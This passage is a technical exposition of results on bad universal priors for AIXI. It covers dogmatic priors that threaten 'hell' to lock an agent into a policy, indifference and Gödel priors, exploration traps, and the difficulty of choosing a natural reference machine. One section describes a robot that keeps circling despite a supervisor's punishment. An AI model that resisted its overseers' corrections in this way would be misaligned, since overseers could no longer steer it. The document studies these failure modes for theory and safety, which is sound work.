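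This version also shows that every universal prior already contains the threat for every computable policy, though usually with too little weight to matter. A program for the twin needs a program for σ, a program for π and a short routine that compares the agent's actions with π's. If π's program and the routine add 30 bits, a standard simplicity prior gives the twin at least about a billionth of σ's weight. The dogmatic prior instead gives the twin more weight than σ.

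The second proof works for any class that contains the twins of its members, if one can choose the weights freely. Leike and Hutter mention an important class that doesn't contain them, the ergodic Markov decision processes. In these environments, the latest percept contains everything relevant about the past, and the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. Hell has no way out, so no environment in this class can contain the threatened punishment. If the effective horizon also grows without limit, the value of a Bayes-optimal policy in this class converges to the best possible value, whatever the prior.

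### Hell and death

The punishing environment could also end the interaction at the first deviation, instead of giving reward 0 forever. This makes no difference to an agent that maximises value, because death and hell are equivalent for such an agent. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves this by adding a death percept, which has reward 0 and repeats forever, to an environment that may end. The new environment assigns the death percept any probability that the original leaves unassigned, and all other percepts keep their probabilities. The death percept adds nothing to the expected reward at any step, so every policy has the same value in both environments.

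A version of ν that stops at the first deviation has the same effect on the agent's choices, because its probabilities still match those of ξ until the agent deviates, its shares are the same, and deviating still has value 0.

All of this depends on 0 being the worst reward. When the probabilities of the next percept sum to 1, subtracting a constant from every reward lowers every policy's value by the same amount and changes no decision. But when the interaction can end, the missing steps contribute 0 both before and after the subtraction. An ending is therefore the worst outcome if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best if they lie between −1 and 0. The same paper proves that an agent that knows its environment and receives negative rewards will choose certain immediate death whenever some action offers it. With non-negative rewards, the agent avoids such an action if some alternative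 has a nonzero value.

In the bandit, subtracting 1 from every reward makes arm A worth −0.7 and arm B worth −0.1. Suppose ν still ends the interaction when the agent pulls B. The agent gives this outcome a probability of 0.909 and a value of 0, while under ξ the pull is worth at least −1. Pulling B is therefore worth at least −0.091, well above −0.7, so the agent pulls it immediately. An unending reward of 0 would also fail to deter the agent. With these rewards, the punishment has to be −1 forever, which makes pulling B worth at most −0.909 and keeps the agent on A.

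Wyeth and Hutter avoid this reversal by treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. They calculate values with a Choquet integral, which for these environments amounts to assuming the worst possible continuation. If rewards are non-negative and 0 is one of them, the worst continuation is 0 forever, and the Choquet value equals the standard value. Hell, death and pessimistic ignorance then all lead to the same decisions. With rewards between −1 and 0, the worst continuation is −1 forever, so the agent has as much reason as before to avoid an ending. Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and leave open whether some other rule would be better justified.

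The two approaches also give different results if the lowest reward is above 0. In the earlier example, the safe action had value 1 and the action that risked ending the interaction had value 2/3, because the ending counted as death. If the ending counts as ignorance, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step. Always taking the risk then has value 4/3, so the agent prefers the risky action.

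Beliefs about death also show what would weaken a threat. Suppose an agent considers two environments that are identical except that one carries a 10 per cent risk of death at every step. Each step the agent survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous environment by 0.9, so after 50 steps they are about half a per cent of what they were. *Death and Suicide* proves that AIXI eventually becomes certain that the actions it is taking won't kill it, whatever the true risk, because it never observes its own death, which would prove it wrong.

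The same reasoning doesn't make AIXI believe that it is immortal. The paper describes an environment in which one action is always safe and the other is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, and since the safe action carries no risk, surviving it is no evidence about the cliff. AIXI therefore continues to believe that a jump might kill it. This belief is true and the caution is sensible, but an agent that pulls arm A for fear of arm B has just as much evidence for a false belief.

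## When the agent keeps to the policy and when it leaves

An agent with a dogmatic prior learns to predict the results of its own policy, and whether it keeps to that policy depends on how much reward it predicts.

### What the agent learns about its own policy

Let μ be the true environment and ξ any mixture that gives μ a positive weight. Leike proves that for every policy π,

V(π, ξ, h) − V(π, μ, h) → 0

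with probability 1, as the history h that π produces in μ grows longer. This result is on-policy value convergence. It holds for a dogmatic mixture too, since that also gives every environment some weight.

In the proof, π fixes the actions, so only the percepts remain to be predicted. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then applies, and the forecasts of ξ and μ converge. A value is the expectation of a number between 0 and 1, so if the two distributions differ by at most 0.02 on every event, the two values also differ by at most 0.02. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that this kind of convergence doesn't require the future to resemble the past.

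Both values in the formula belong to the same policy, and Leike stresses that neither needs to be near the best possible value in μ. The agent's forecasts keep coming true, so it has no failed predictions to learn from. To correct its beliefs about other actions, it would need data from taking an action that π wouldn't take, for instance if a technician overrode its controls and made it pull arm B of the bandit once.

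### The threshold

The theorem on dogmatic priors guarantees that the agent follows π while V(π, ξ, h) is above ε. At or below ε, the agent may either follow π or leave it.

Suppose the agent considers an action b that π wouldn't take, and let V*(ξ, h b) be the value under ξ of the best plan that starts with b. Only ξ's share of the agent's belief, ε/(1+ε), gives this plan any value, so leaving can pay only if

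V*(ξ, h b) > ((1+ε)/ε) · V(π, ξ, h).

With ε = 0.1, the agent leaves π only if ξ, the small undogmatic share of its belief, assigns leaving more than 11 times the expected value of staying. With ε = 0.01, the ratio must exceed 101. If ε is 0.1 and the expected value of π drops to 0.05, the theorem no longer applies, but the agent still stays unless ξ assigns some other action an expected value above 0.55. Even then, it may prefer to follow π a little longer and leave later.

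Leike and Hutter say that an agent that leaves the policy doesn't have much to lose. After the first deviation, ν gives reward 0 whatever the agent does, so it no longer favours any plan over another. From then on, the agent chooses as an agent with the ordinary mixture ξ would.

### Punishing the agent for staying

Suppose a supervisor wants to stop a robot that drives in circles because of a dogmatic prior. Promising a reward for leaving won't work while circling yields more than ε, because the promised reward can't exceed 1. The supervisor has to cut the reward for circling.

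If the supervisor gives a reward of exactly 0 at every step, the robot eventually stops circling. To see why, assume that the true environment is deterministic, and consider an environment σ that copies it while the robot circles but gives a reward of 1 at every step after the first deviation. While the robot circles, σ predicts every percept correctly, so its weight never falls, and the expected value of leaving stays at or above some fixed c > 0. If the robot circled forever, on-policy convergence would bring its estimate of its own future reward down to 0. Leaving would be the better choice once that estimate fell below c, so the robot can't circle forever.

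The robot may circle for a very long time, though. If ξ estimated the reward by Laplace's rule and ε were one in a million, the robot wouldn't leave before getting about a million rewards of zero in a row.

A few accidental rewards can make the supervisor's punishment fail. Suppose a fault in the reward channel gives a reward of 1 at random, about once in every 1,000 steps. Circling then has a true value of 0.001, and the robot's estimate converges to that. With ε = 0.0001, leaving would need a value above 10, which is impossible. Once the estimate has settled, the robot keeps circling under almost constant punishment. The supervisor would have to reduce the faults to fewer than one in 10,000 steps, and a smaller ε would require even fewer.

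### Prediction, loops and an imaginary trap

Leike and Hutter apply the theorem to a task in which the agent guesses the bits of a sequence and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess and 0 for each wrong one. Suppose every bit is 0 and π guesses 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and so on. π is right on every third bit, so its average reward is 1/3, whereas guessing by coin flip would average 1/2. With the discount γₜ = 0.9^t, the value of π is about 0.30 just after a correct guess and 0.37 just before the next one. Once ξ has learned this pattern of rewards, an ε of 0.1 is small enough to hold the agent to π.

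The agent does worse than chance even though it can learn the sequence. If its observations show the true bits, it learns to predict each 0 with near certainty but still guesses 1 two times out of three. If the same mixture were used only for prediction, it would soon stop making errors.

A dogmatic prior can also hold the agent in a loop in a Markov decision process. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes software for running small versions of these agents, includes a suitable environment. One action gives an immediate reward of 5 and returns the agent to the start of a chain of states. The other moves it along the chain and gives no reward until the end, where it gives 100. If the full circuit takes six steps, completing it repeatedly averages about 17 per step. Dividing all rewards by 100 puts them in the usual range, so the short loop yields 0.05 per step and the full circuit about 0.17. A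 prior that is dogmatic about the short loop can keep the agent there if ε is below 0.05. Leike and Hutter note that any loop with a nonzero expected reward would work.

A demonstration in the same software produces lock-in from a simpler belief. The agent starts in the corner of a grid and gives a 99 per cent probability to a trap on each neighbouring tile, although the grid has no traps. Waiting costs 1 per step, a trap costs 5 per step forever, and a dispenser elsewhere on the grid pays 100. Even if a safe step led straight to 100 at every later step, moving would be worth at most

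0.01 · 100 − 0.99 · 5 = −3.95 per step.

The agent stays in the corner and never discovers its mistake. The prior keeps it there by exaggerating the danger of the neighbouring tiles, which is enough alone, even though the prior contains no built-in policy.

### Imitating any computable policy

The main theorem requires π to keep earning more than ε under ξ, but Leike and Hutter derive a corollary without this condition. For every computable policy π and every ε > 0, there is a universal mixture whose AIXI agent's value at the start of its life is within ε of π's in every environment, including incomputable ones.

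The proof fixes the agent's first k steps and lets discounting cover the rest:

1. Choose k so large that the rewards after step k carry less than a share ε of the total discount. With γₜ = 0.99^t and ε = 0.01, k is 459.
2. Find a number ε′ that is smaller than V(π, ξ, h) for every history h of at most k steps. For a finite number of steps, a small enough number always exists.
3. Build the dogmatic prior for π with ε′ in place of ε. The agent now takes π's action at each of the first k steps, whatever percepts it receives.

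The agent and π then earn the same expected reward for k steps in any environment, and the remaining steps change the value by less than ε. The agent may abandon π after step k, since the corollary doesn't cover those steps, but by then less than 1 per cent of the discounted reward is left.

This guarantee can require a very extreme prior. Suppose each percept is a reward of either 0 or 1. For each history of 459 steps, some environment reproduces its rewards and then gives a reward of 1 forever. Describing that environment takes at most about 459 bits plus a short program, and its weight never falls while its predictions are correct. An ε′ somewhat below 2^(−459), or about 10^(−138), is therefore always small enough, but it leaves the ordinary mixture with only a tiny share of the agent's belief. In an environment where π earns a steady reward, as in the bandit, a much less extreme prior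 usually has the same effect.

For an agent with a finite lifetime m, rewards after step m don't count, so the agent can imitate any deterministic policy exactly, computable or not. In a life of three steps with two possible actions and two possible percepts, a policy makes one choice at the first step, two at the second (one for each possible first percept) and four at the third. These seven choices allow 128 policies, and for each one there is a universal prior under which only that policy's actions are optimal.

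### Agents that look one step ahead

The threat can fail if the agent cares only about the next reward. Leike and Hutter cite Hutter's earlier result that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction in this case, and comment that the agent is "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it".

In the example with the zeros, π guesses wrongly twice before each correct guess. A one-step agent that has learned this expects no reward for the wrong guesses and ignores the reward that comes later. Hell would also give a reward of 0, so the agent loses nothing by guessing 0 instead, and ξ assigns some probability to a reward for that guess.

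The agent makes a bounded number of errors on any computable sequence. Let w be its current weight for the true environment, which gives a reward of 1 for the correct guess. The correct guess then has an expected reward of at least w. If the agent makes the other guess, the expected reward of that guess must also be at least w, so the agent assigns a probability of at most 1 − w to a reward of 0. When the agent receives the 0, Bayes' rule multiplies w by at least 1/(1 − w), which lowers 1/w by at least 1. Since w can't exceed 1, the agent makes fewer errors than the initial value of 1/w.

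If the true environment has a 10-bit description, the agent makes at most 1,024 errors, compared with 10 for a pure predictor. A dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1 can divide the environment's initial weight by 20, which raises the agent's limit to 20,480 and the predictor's to about 14. The agent does recover from the bad prior, but it can make many more errors than the predictor first.

The exception is narrower than the remark about hedonism suggests, because the punishing environment withholds the reward for the deviating action as well as all later rewards. A one-step agent on arm A of the bandit expects 0.3 from another pull of A and at most 0.091 from arm B, so it stays with A. A one-step agent also keeps to π in prediction if π always guesses 0 and the bits are random, with a 1 two-thirds of the time. Each guess of 0 has an expected reward of 1/3, which the agent would risk by guessing 1.

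### Environments without a hell

The agent can also escape if it considers only environments from which it can recover. Hutter proved the general result behind this, the self-optimising theorem, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002). Roughly, if some method learns to act well in every environment in a class, the Bayes-optimal policy for that class does too.

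Leike gives a more careful version. Suppose a policy π produces the history in the true environment μ, and there is a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, … such that, in every environment of the class, the gap between the value of πₜ and the best possible value goes to 0 along this history. Then the gap for the Bayes-optimal policy in μ also goes to 0 along this history.

To prove this, let D be the gap for πₜ, averaged over all environments with their current weights. The Bayes-optimal policy is at least as good as πₜ under the mixture, so its average gap is at most D. No gap is negative, so the Bayes-optimal policy's gap in μ alone is at most

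D / w(μ | h).

If D is 0.001 and μ has a weight of 0.1, the policy's value in μ is within 0.01 of the best possible. As the history grows, D goes to 0, while the weight of the true environment stays bounded away from 0 with probability 1.

Leike reports that this theorem has caused great confusion, because a later statement of it by Hutter wasn't explicit about where the histories come from. If π explores thoroughly, the theorem implies that a Bayesian agent would act well after taking over π's history. It doesn't imply that the agent would explore thoroughly itself. That conclusion requires the condition to hold on the agent's own history. Hutter remarks that this history is hard to characterise, so one usually has to prove the condition for every possible history of actions.

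The class of all computable environments doesn't meet the condition. Suppose the agent has always followed π. Its history is then compatible with an environment where leaving π would earn more reward, and also with a twin of that environment that punishes leaving. No policy comes close to the best value in both, because the agent has to leave π to do well in the first, and leaving is ruinous in the second.

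Ergodic finite-state Markov decision processes meet this condition if the effective horizon grows without limit. In Hutter's proof, πₜ ignores the history before step t, acts at random for a while, estimates how each action changes the state, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. This works after any history because the agent can always reach the states it needs to try. The random phase must be long enough to give good estimates but short compared with the horizon.

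Hutter also calculates how much an agent loses by acting at random for part of its life, when its goal is to maximise its average reward over m steps. If it acts at random for about m^(2/3) steps, its average reward falls short of the maximum by at most a constant times m^(−1/3), where the constant depends on the environment. In a life of a million steps, the random phase takes 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of the total, and the errors in the agent's estimates are also of the order of 1 per cent.

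Leike emphasises that ergodicity helps only if every process in the agent's mixture is ergodic. The chain environment in *AIXIjs* is ergodic, but AIXI doesn't know this when it starts. Its prior also includes environments with a hell, which can keep it in the short loop.

### Why the horizon has to grow

A prior that includes no hell can still give high probability to a long but finite punishment. Suppose the agent knows that arm A gives an average reward of 0.3. It assigns 99 per cent probability to an environment where pulling arm B brings 1,000 steps of zero reward before the agent can return to arm A, and 1 per cent to one where arm B safely gives a reward of 0.9. Both environments are ergodic. Arm A behaves the same way in both, so pulling it doesn't change these probabilities.

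If a share s of the agent's remaining discounted reward falls within the next 1,000 steps, trying arm B is worth

0.01 · 0.9 + 0.99 · 0.3 · (1 − s).

The table compares this value for two kinds of discounting. Pulling arm A forever is worth 0.3 throughout.

| Age of the agent in steps | Trying arm B, with γₜ = 1/t² | Trying arm B, with γₜ = 0.99^t |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.158 | 0.009 |
| 10,000 | 0.279 | 0.009 |
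| 100,000 | 0.303 | 0.009 |

With discounts of 1/t², the agent's horizon grows with its age, so a 1,000-step punishment takes up a smaller and smaller share of the remaining discount weight. From about step 48,500, trying arm B is worth more than never trying it. A prior with a longer punishment delays this point but can't prevent it.

With geometric discounting, the horizon stays the same length as the agent ages, so losing 1,000 steps always means losing nearly all of its discounted reward, and it never tries arm B. A more patient agent with γₜ = 0.99999^t would try it, because 1,000 steps then account for only about 1 per cent of the discounted reward. But a threat of 10,000 steps would put almost 10 per cent at risk and keep that agent on arm A as well. For any fixed discount rate, a long enough finite punishment has the same effect as hell. Leike concludes that under such discounting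 a dogmatic prior can lock in a Bayesian agent even if the agent considers only ergodic environments.

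## Two other constructions: the indifference prior and the Gödel prior

A dogmatic prior makes one policy look far better than the rest. Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, a universal prior that makes every policy look equally good, so AIXI has no reason to choose one action over another. Their construction works for any finite lifetime m. Leike's thesis adds the Gödel prior, which stops a computable relative of AIXI from acting at all.

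### Scrambling the agent's actions

Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. An ordinary reference machine U reads a program p and the agent's actions, and prints percepts. The new machine U′ first reads m extra bits, s₁ to sₘ, and uses them as a mask. It combines each of the agent's first m actions with the matching bit by exclusive-or (written ⊕), so a mask bit of 0 leaves the action alone and a mask bit of 1 swaps it for the other action. It then runs p on the result:

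U′(s₁…sₘp, a₁…aₜ) = U(p, a₁⊕s₁, …, aₜ⊕sₜ), where sₖ = 0 for every k > m.

U′ is universal, because a program that starts with m zeros does exactly what the rest of it would do on U.

The agent's mixture ξ′ comes from running U′ on coin flips. It ignores the first m actions, for the following reasons:

1. The mask consists of m coin flips, so each of the 2^m possible masks has probability 2^(−m).
2. Whatever m actions the agent takes, each mask turns them into a different sequence. The 2^m masks therefore produce all 2^m possible sequences, each exactly once.
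3. The probability of the first m percepts is therefore the plain average of ξ(percepts | b) over all action sequences b. The agent's own actions make no difference to this average.
4. Rewards after step m don't count, so every policy has the same value.

For m = 2, suppose the ordinary mixture ξ gives the action pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 the values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The table shows which pair reaches U under each mask, with its value in brackets.

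| Agent's actions | Mask 00 | Mask 01 | Mask 10 | Mask 11 | Value under ξ′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 (0.2) | 01 (0.4) | 10 (0.6) | 11 (0.8) | 0.5 |
| 01 | 01 (0.4) | 00 (0.2) | 11 (0.8) | 10 (0.6) | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 (0.6) | 11 (0.8) | 00 (0.2) | 01 (0.4) | 0.5 |
| 11 | 11 (0.8) | 10 (0.6) | 01 (0.4) | 00 (0.2) | 0.5 |

Reacting to the first percept doesn't help either. A high first reward may reveal the first mask bit, but the second bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose the agent lives for 1,000 steps in an environment where action 1 is always rewarded and action 0 never is. After 500 steps of trying both, it still expects the same reward from either action. Even if it knew that U rewards a 1, it wouldn't know which action will reach U as a 1 next. The one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with an equally long random key, hides messages in the same way.

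If there are n actions, with n greater than two, the machine numbers them from 0 to n − 1 and adds a random number to each, wrapping around to 0 after n − 1.

All policies are optimal under ξ′, including the best and the worst policy for the true environment, so the agent's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties. If it always takes the first action on a list, it will repeat that action for its whole lifetime. A single indifference prior makes every policy optimal, whereas each policy needs its own dogmatic prior. A pure predictor would be unaffected, since it takes no actions for the mask to scramble.

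### When the agent outlives the mask

Leike and Hutter point out that the result fails if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same. If a designer builds U′ for two steps but the agent lives for three, its third action reaches U unchanged. If a 1 at that point has the higher expected reward under ξ, the agent will choose it, and policies that choose 0 there are no longer optimal. The first two actions remain tied, because the average still runs over all four pairs.

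A mask can cover any finite lifetime if it is long enough, but it cannot cover an infinite one. If U′ scrambled every action forever, its percepts would never depend on what the agent did. It would then give no weight to environments where actions matter, so it would not be universal.

Even if an agent lives forever, a long mask can leave its choices to the tie-breaking rule during the steps that account for almost all of its discounted reward. With the discount γₜ = 0.99^t, a 459-bit mask does this until only about 1 per cent of that reward is left.

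### AIXItl

Since no program can compute AIXI, Hutter designed a version called AIXItl that a program can run in principle. Here t is a limit on computing time per step, and l is a limit on program length. At every step, each of many candidate programs outputs an action and a number meant to be a lower bound on its policy's expected future reward under ξ. AIXItl takes the action that comes with the highest number.

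Without any checks, a program that always claimed the maximum would win. AIXItl therefore accepts a program p only if it finds a proof that p never claims more than its policy's true value under ξ, at any step and after any history. Hutter calls this condition VA(p), short for "valid approximation". The algorithm works as follows:

1. Go through all possible proofs up to a fixed length, and keep every program for which one of them establishes VA(p).
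2. Discard the programs that are longer than l bits.
3. At each step, run the remaining programs on the history so far. If one takes longer than t, stop it and count its claim as 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest claim.

The computation required is enormous. Checking all proofs of n bits takes on the order of n² · 2^n time, and every later step takes on the order of 2^l · t. If the limit l is 100 bits, 2^l is about 10^30.

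Hutter proved that AIXItl's claims are at least as high as those of any program that stays within the limits and has a short enough proof. He acknowledged that some good programs may have no proof, but argued that others with proofs come as close as one likes to the best possible value. Such a program searches for lower bounds on the best value, stops after a set time, and outputs the highest bound it has found as its claim. But for some reference machines, even these programs have no proof.

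### A machine that might misbehave

The proofs need a formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. Leike uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A system is consistent if it contains no proof of a contradiction. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

Let q be a program that derives the consequences of PA one after another and halts if it finds a contradiction. If PA is consistent, q runs forever, but PA can't prove that it does. The new machine U′ does the following at step k:

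- It runs q for k steps.
- If q has halted, it outputs a claim of 2.
- Otherwise, it runs the agent's candidate program exactly as U would.

Values lie between 0 and 1, so a claim of 2 is always false. If q ever halted, every program on U′ would make this false claim, and none would satisfy VA(p). PA can prove this conditional. So if PA could prove that even one program satisfies VA(p), it could also prove that q never halts, which means that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, no such proof exists, so AIXItl accepts no programs, however high its limits on time, program length and proof length.

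Even a program that always claims 0 fails the test. Its claims would be trivially valid on U, because no value is negative, but on U′, PA can't prove that the machine will never replace the 0 with a 2.

In fact q never halts, so U′ and U give the same output for every program. The Gödel prior therefore doesn't change the weight of any environment, and AIXI would behave as before. The prior harms only AIXItl, because AIXItl needs a proof and not just a true statement.

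Two changes to the design would avoid the problem. The first is to use a stronger formal system, such as standard set theory, which can prove that PA is consistent and therefore that U′ is harmless. But the same construction works against the stronger system if the program searches for contradictions in that system instead. The second change, which Hutter mentions as an alternative to a single proof covering all steps, is to check claims one step at a time. For any particular number of steps, PA can prove that q hasn't halted by then, because the proof only has to trace the computation that far, but PA can't prove that q never halts.

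Hutter expected AIXItl to behave more and more like AIXI as its limits grow, but the Gödel prior is a counterexample. Leike also calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated". Another way to get a computable agent is to run a program that keeps improving its estimate of a nearly optimal action, and stop it after a fixed time. Unlike AIXItl, this agent approaches AIXI as the time limit grows.

*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) describes an agent that models environments in a programming language in which every program finishes. The agent calculates expected rewards directly, to any precision, with no limit on program length. It needs no proofs of claimed values, so the Gödel prior has no proofs to block. Exact ties in expected reward could still keep the calculation from ending, so Katayama sets the last digits of the prior weights at random, which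 removes ties with probability 1. This would also break the ties of an indifference prior, but the agent's choices would then depend on the random digits instead of evidence.

### Which failures experience can repair

The three bad priors interfere with the agent at different points. A dogmatic prior distorts what the agent believes about actions it hasn't tried, an indifference prior removes the link between actions and results, and the Gödel prior blocks a proof that AIXItl needs before its first step.

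| Prior | What it requires | What the agent does | Can experience repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogmatic | A computable policy that keeps earning more than ε, or any policy if the lifetime is finite | Follows that policy | Yes, if something makes the agent try other actions, or if its reward falls low enough |
| Indifference | A finite lifetime, with a mask at least as long | Whatever its tie-breaking rule selects | No, not within that lifetime |
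| Gödel | An agent that accepts only programs with proofs in one fixed formal system | Nothing, because it has no program to run | No, but a different proof requirement can |

A technician who overrode the controls could free the dogmatic agent from its false belief. If the technician made the indifferent agent try every action, the agent would learn nothing useful for its next choice, because it still wouldn't know the next mask bit. AIXItl's list of programs would still be empty after such an override.

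### Priors that cause too much exploration

A bad prior can also make an agent reckless if the threat in the dogmatic construction is replaced with a promise of reward. Here ν copies the ordinary mixture ξ until the agent takes some action b, then gives a reward of 1 forever. With the same weights as in the bandit example, ν's share of the agent's belief stays at 0.909 until the agent tries b. Trying b is therefore worth at least 0.909, so an agent that earns 0.3 per step will try it, even if ξ correctly predicts that b leads to hell.

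The agent tests this false belief by acting on it, whereas lock-in depends on a belief that the agent never tests. If b is harmless, the first reward below 1 refutes ν and the agent can go back to what it was doing. If b leads into a trap, the agent learns of its mistake too late. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that whether AIXI avoids traps or is steered into them depends on its prior.

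Even many failed tests of an action may not rule out that it will yield a reward later. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives an example in which action 0 always yields reward 1/2, while action 1 yields 0 until some unknown step i and 1 from then on. The prior assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 never yielding a reward, and 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each starting step i. The agent explores early on. If it tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward, the probability that action 1 will ever yield one drops to 1/103, and the agent stops exploring.

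Suppose we lower the probability that action 1 never yields a reward to one in a million, and scale up the other probabilities to compensate. After the same failure at step 100, the agent is still about 99.99 per cent sure that action 1 will yield a reward one day. It would have to fail at around step one million before it thought action 1 was as likely never to yield a reward as to yield one later. If action 1 never does, the agent loses half a point of reward with each of these attempts.

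Small experiments show milder versions of this. In one *AIXIjs* simulation, an agent sometimes finds the reward dispenser and then walks away, because it still assigns substantial probability to other dispensers elsewhere on the grid. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) varies the prior over rewards in a task where an agent can listen for information before trying to reach a treasure. The agent listens longer when the prior is more optimistic, and at the most optimistic setting it never stops listening.

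In a forum discussion of the 2015 result, *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, one participant suggests a training period in which an operator forces the agent to try many actions. Another replies by describing a prior that favours an environment just like ours, except that wonderful things happen if someone blows up the sun. No training period could safely test that belief, so the agent would still hold it afterwards.

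Participants in the same discussion consider whether a minimum rate of exploration could be set without reference to the prior. One objects by imagining two physical theories that fit all the evidence so far, and an experiment that would tell them apart but destroy the universe if the first theory is true. Whether to run the experiment depends on how probable the first theory is, and the existing evidence doesn't settle that.

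## Attempts to rule out bad reference machines

The machines that produce the bad priors look contrived. Nobody would design a programming language in which one of the shortest programs punishes the agent forever for leaving a particular policy, unless they wanted the agent to fail. Leike and Hutter agree that the dogmatic and indifference machines are unnatural, and hope that their results can guide the search for a natural one. But a rule that excludes bad machines needs a definition of a natural machine, which has proved difficult to find.

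### Short compilers in both directions

One test, which goes back to Hutter, starts with a trusted machine U and accepts another machine U′ only if U can run it with a short compiler. This excludes machines with a lot of built-in information, such as the full text of a favoured hypothesis. Leike and Hutter add the reverse requirement, a short compiler for U on U′, which excludes machines that make ordinary programs much longer. They give these upper bounds for their own two machines, in bits:

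| Bad machine U′ | Compiler for U′ on U | Compiler for U on U′ |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior | K(U) + K(m) + O(1) | m |
| Dogmatic prior | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + O(1) | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U on U itself, and O(1) is the length of a fixed routine that doesn't depend on m, π or ε.

The test works fairly well against the indifference prior. The prior's mask needs one bit for each step of the agent's lifetime, so a machine that scrambles a million actions adds a million bits to every program.

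For the dogmatic prior with the policy "always output 0" and ε = 0.001, the compiler for U on U′ needs about 10 bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. Counting the factor of ½ in the weight ε/2 that the construction gives to ξ would add one more bit. In the other direction, the policy is about as short as a policy can be, and 0.001 is also easy to describe. Nearly all the length therefore comes from K(U) and the fixed routine, which any machine defined as a modification of U would also need.

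Whether 10 bits is a lot depends on how much reasonable machines differ from each other. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) reports that Andrey Kolmogorov expected complexities on reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, but not by tens of thousands. The dogmatic machine easily meets that standard in the return direction. It would meet it even with an ε of about 2^(−459), which is small enough to guarantee 459 steps of obedience in the earlier example with two percepts.

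A stricter limit wouldn't help much. If the return compiler could have at most 5 bits, ε could still be 1/32, and the agent would keep to its policy as long as it expected more than about 3 per cent of the maximum reward. Limiting the compiler in the other direction to fewer than K(U) bits might exclude the dogmatic machine, but it would probably exclude most ordinary alternatives to U as well. The test protects the agent from policies with long descriptions, such as one that looks up its actions in a huge table, but it offers least protection against the simplest policies, such as doing nothing.

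### The machine that does the measuring

The test also assumes that U is a good machine. If someone instead trusts the dogmatic machine and tests U against it, the two compilers are the same as before, with the columns of the table swapped. Compiler lengths show how far apart two machines are, but not which one is bad. Leike and Hutter conclude that the test only moves the problem to the choice of which machine to test against.

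A stricter definition of universality doesn't narrow the choice either. Some textbooks require only that a machine be optimal, meaning that no other machine gives descriptions that are shorter by more than a constant. Others require that it can simulate every other machine once it has read a suitable prefix. Bauwens and colleagues prove that for every optimal machine, some machine that meets the stricter requirement gives every string exactly the same complexity. On any optimal machine, programs that start with enough zeros are never the shortest for their output, so one can redefine the machine to run a standard universal machine on those programs without changing the complexity of any string.

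### Choosing an ordinary programming language

A more practical suggestion is to use an existing language, such as C++ or Lisp, without adding anything strange. Its designers had no policy for AIXI in mind, so a strong bias towards any one policy would be a coincidence. A better argument is that in an ordinary language, an environment's punishing twin usually has a longer description than the environment itself, and so a lower weight.

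This makes deliberate dogmatism unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the agent will explore enough. The agent's caution depends on all the environments that fit its history, including dangerous ones that aren't twins of other environments. For example, a program for an environment where the first use of action 7 ends all reward has to include the number 7, but not a policy. Whether such environments outweigh the ones where action 7 gives high reward depends on details of the language, and Leike and Hutter's theorems don't answer this for C++ or any other existing language.

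Those details can matter a great deal. Leonid Levin, who developed much of the theory alongside Kolmogorov, pointed out that complexity often appears in an exponent, so a tolerable difference between machines is only tens of bits. Bauwens and colleagues illustrate this with statistical evidence. If 1,000 supposed coin flips can be described in 980 bits, the evidence against a fair coin has an effective p-value of 2^(−20), or about one in a million. In a language that needs 20 more bits to describe the same string, that evidence disappears. They see no practical hope of using such a measure as a formal standard of proof in court. AIXI's weights are also exponential in complexity, and in the lever example, changing two descriptions by one bit each decided whether the agent ever tried the better lever.

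Real languages seem to differ by far more than that. Bauwens and colleagues recall that on old 8-bit computers, an interpreter for a language like Pascal could fit into a few kilobytes, which suggests constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits. With a 10,000-bit compiler, the relative weights of two environments can change by a factor as large as 2^10,000, so we can infer almost nothing about one language from a guarantee for another.

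### Agreeing on one machine

If no machine is uniquely right, people could agree on one. Levin proposed a specific construction and expected it to differ from other natural choices by at most a few hundred bits, and perhaps only by tens. Gregory Chaitin defined complexity with a version of Lisp. John Tromp used combinatory logic, a minimal language for combining functions, in which a universal program takes 425 bits. Fixing the language turns the unspecified constants in theorems into specific numbers. For instance, Tromp proved that the complexity of a pair of strings is at most 1,876 bits more than the complexity of the first string plus that of the second given a shortest program for the first. According to Bauwens and colleagues, though, nobody else seems to have made essential use of Levin's or Chaitin's machine.

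Agreement on a machine would still make results comparable and prevent anyone from choosing a machine to suit a conclusion, but it wouldn't make the machine safe for an agent. Although a small machine has little room for a hidden ideology, the compiler test showed that a simple threat doesn't need much.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* makes the choice of machine less important by giving the predictor access to everything its designers know. Programs can read a second input, called an oracle, which might hold a snapshot of the World Wide Web, and the predictor favours programs that are short given this input. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a program that can look it up needs only its address. Similarly, if the designers know of a better language than the reference machine's own, a short program can find an interpreter for it in the oracle. The paper proves that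 another predictor can do substantially better than this one only if its code contains information about the data that the oracle lacks.

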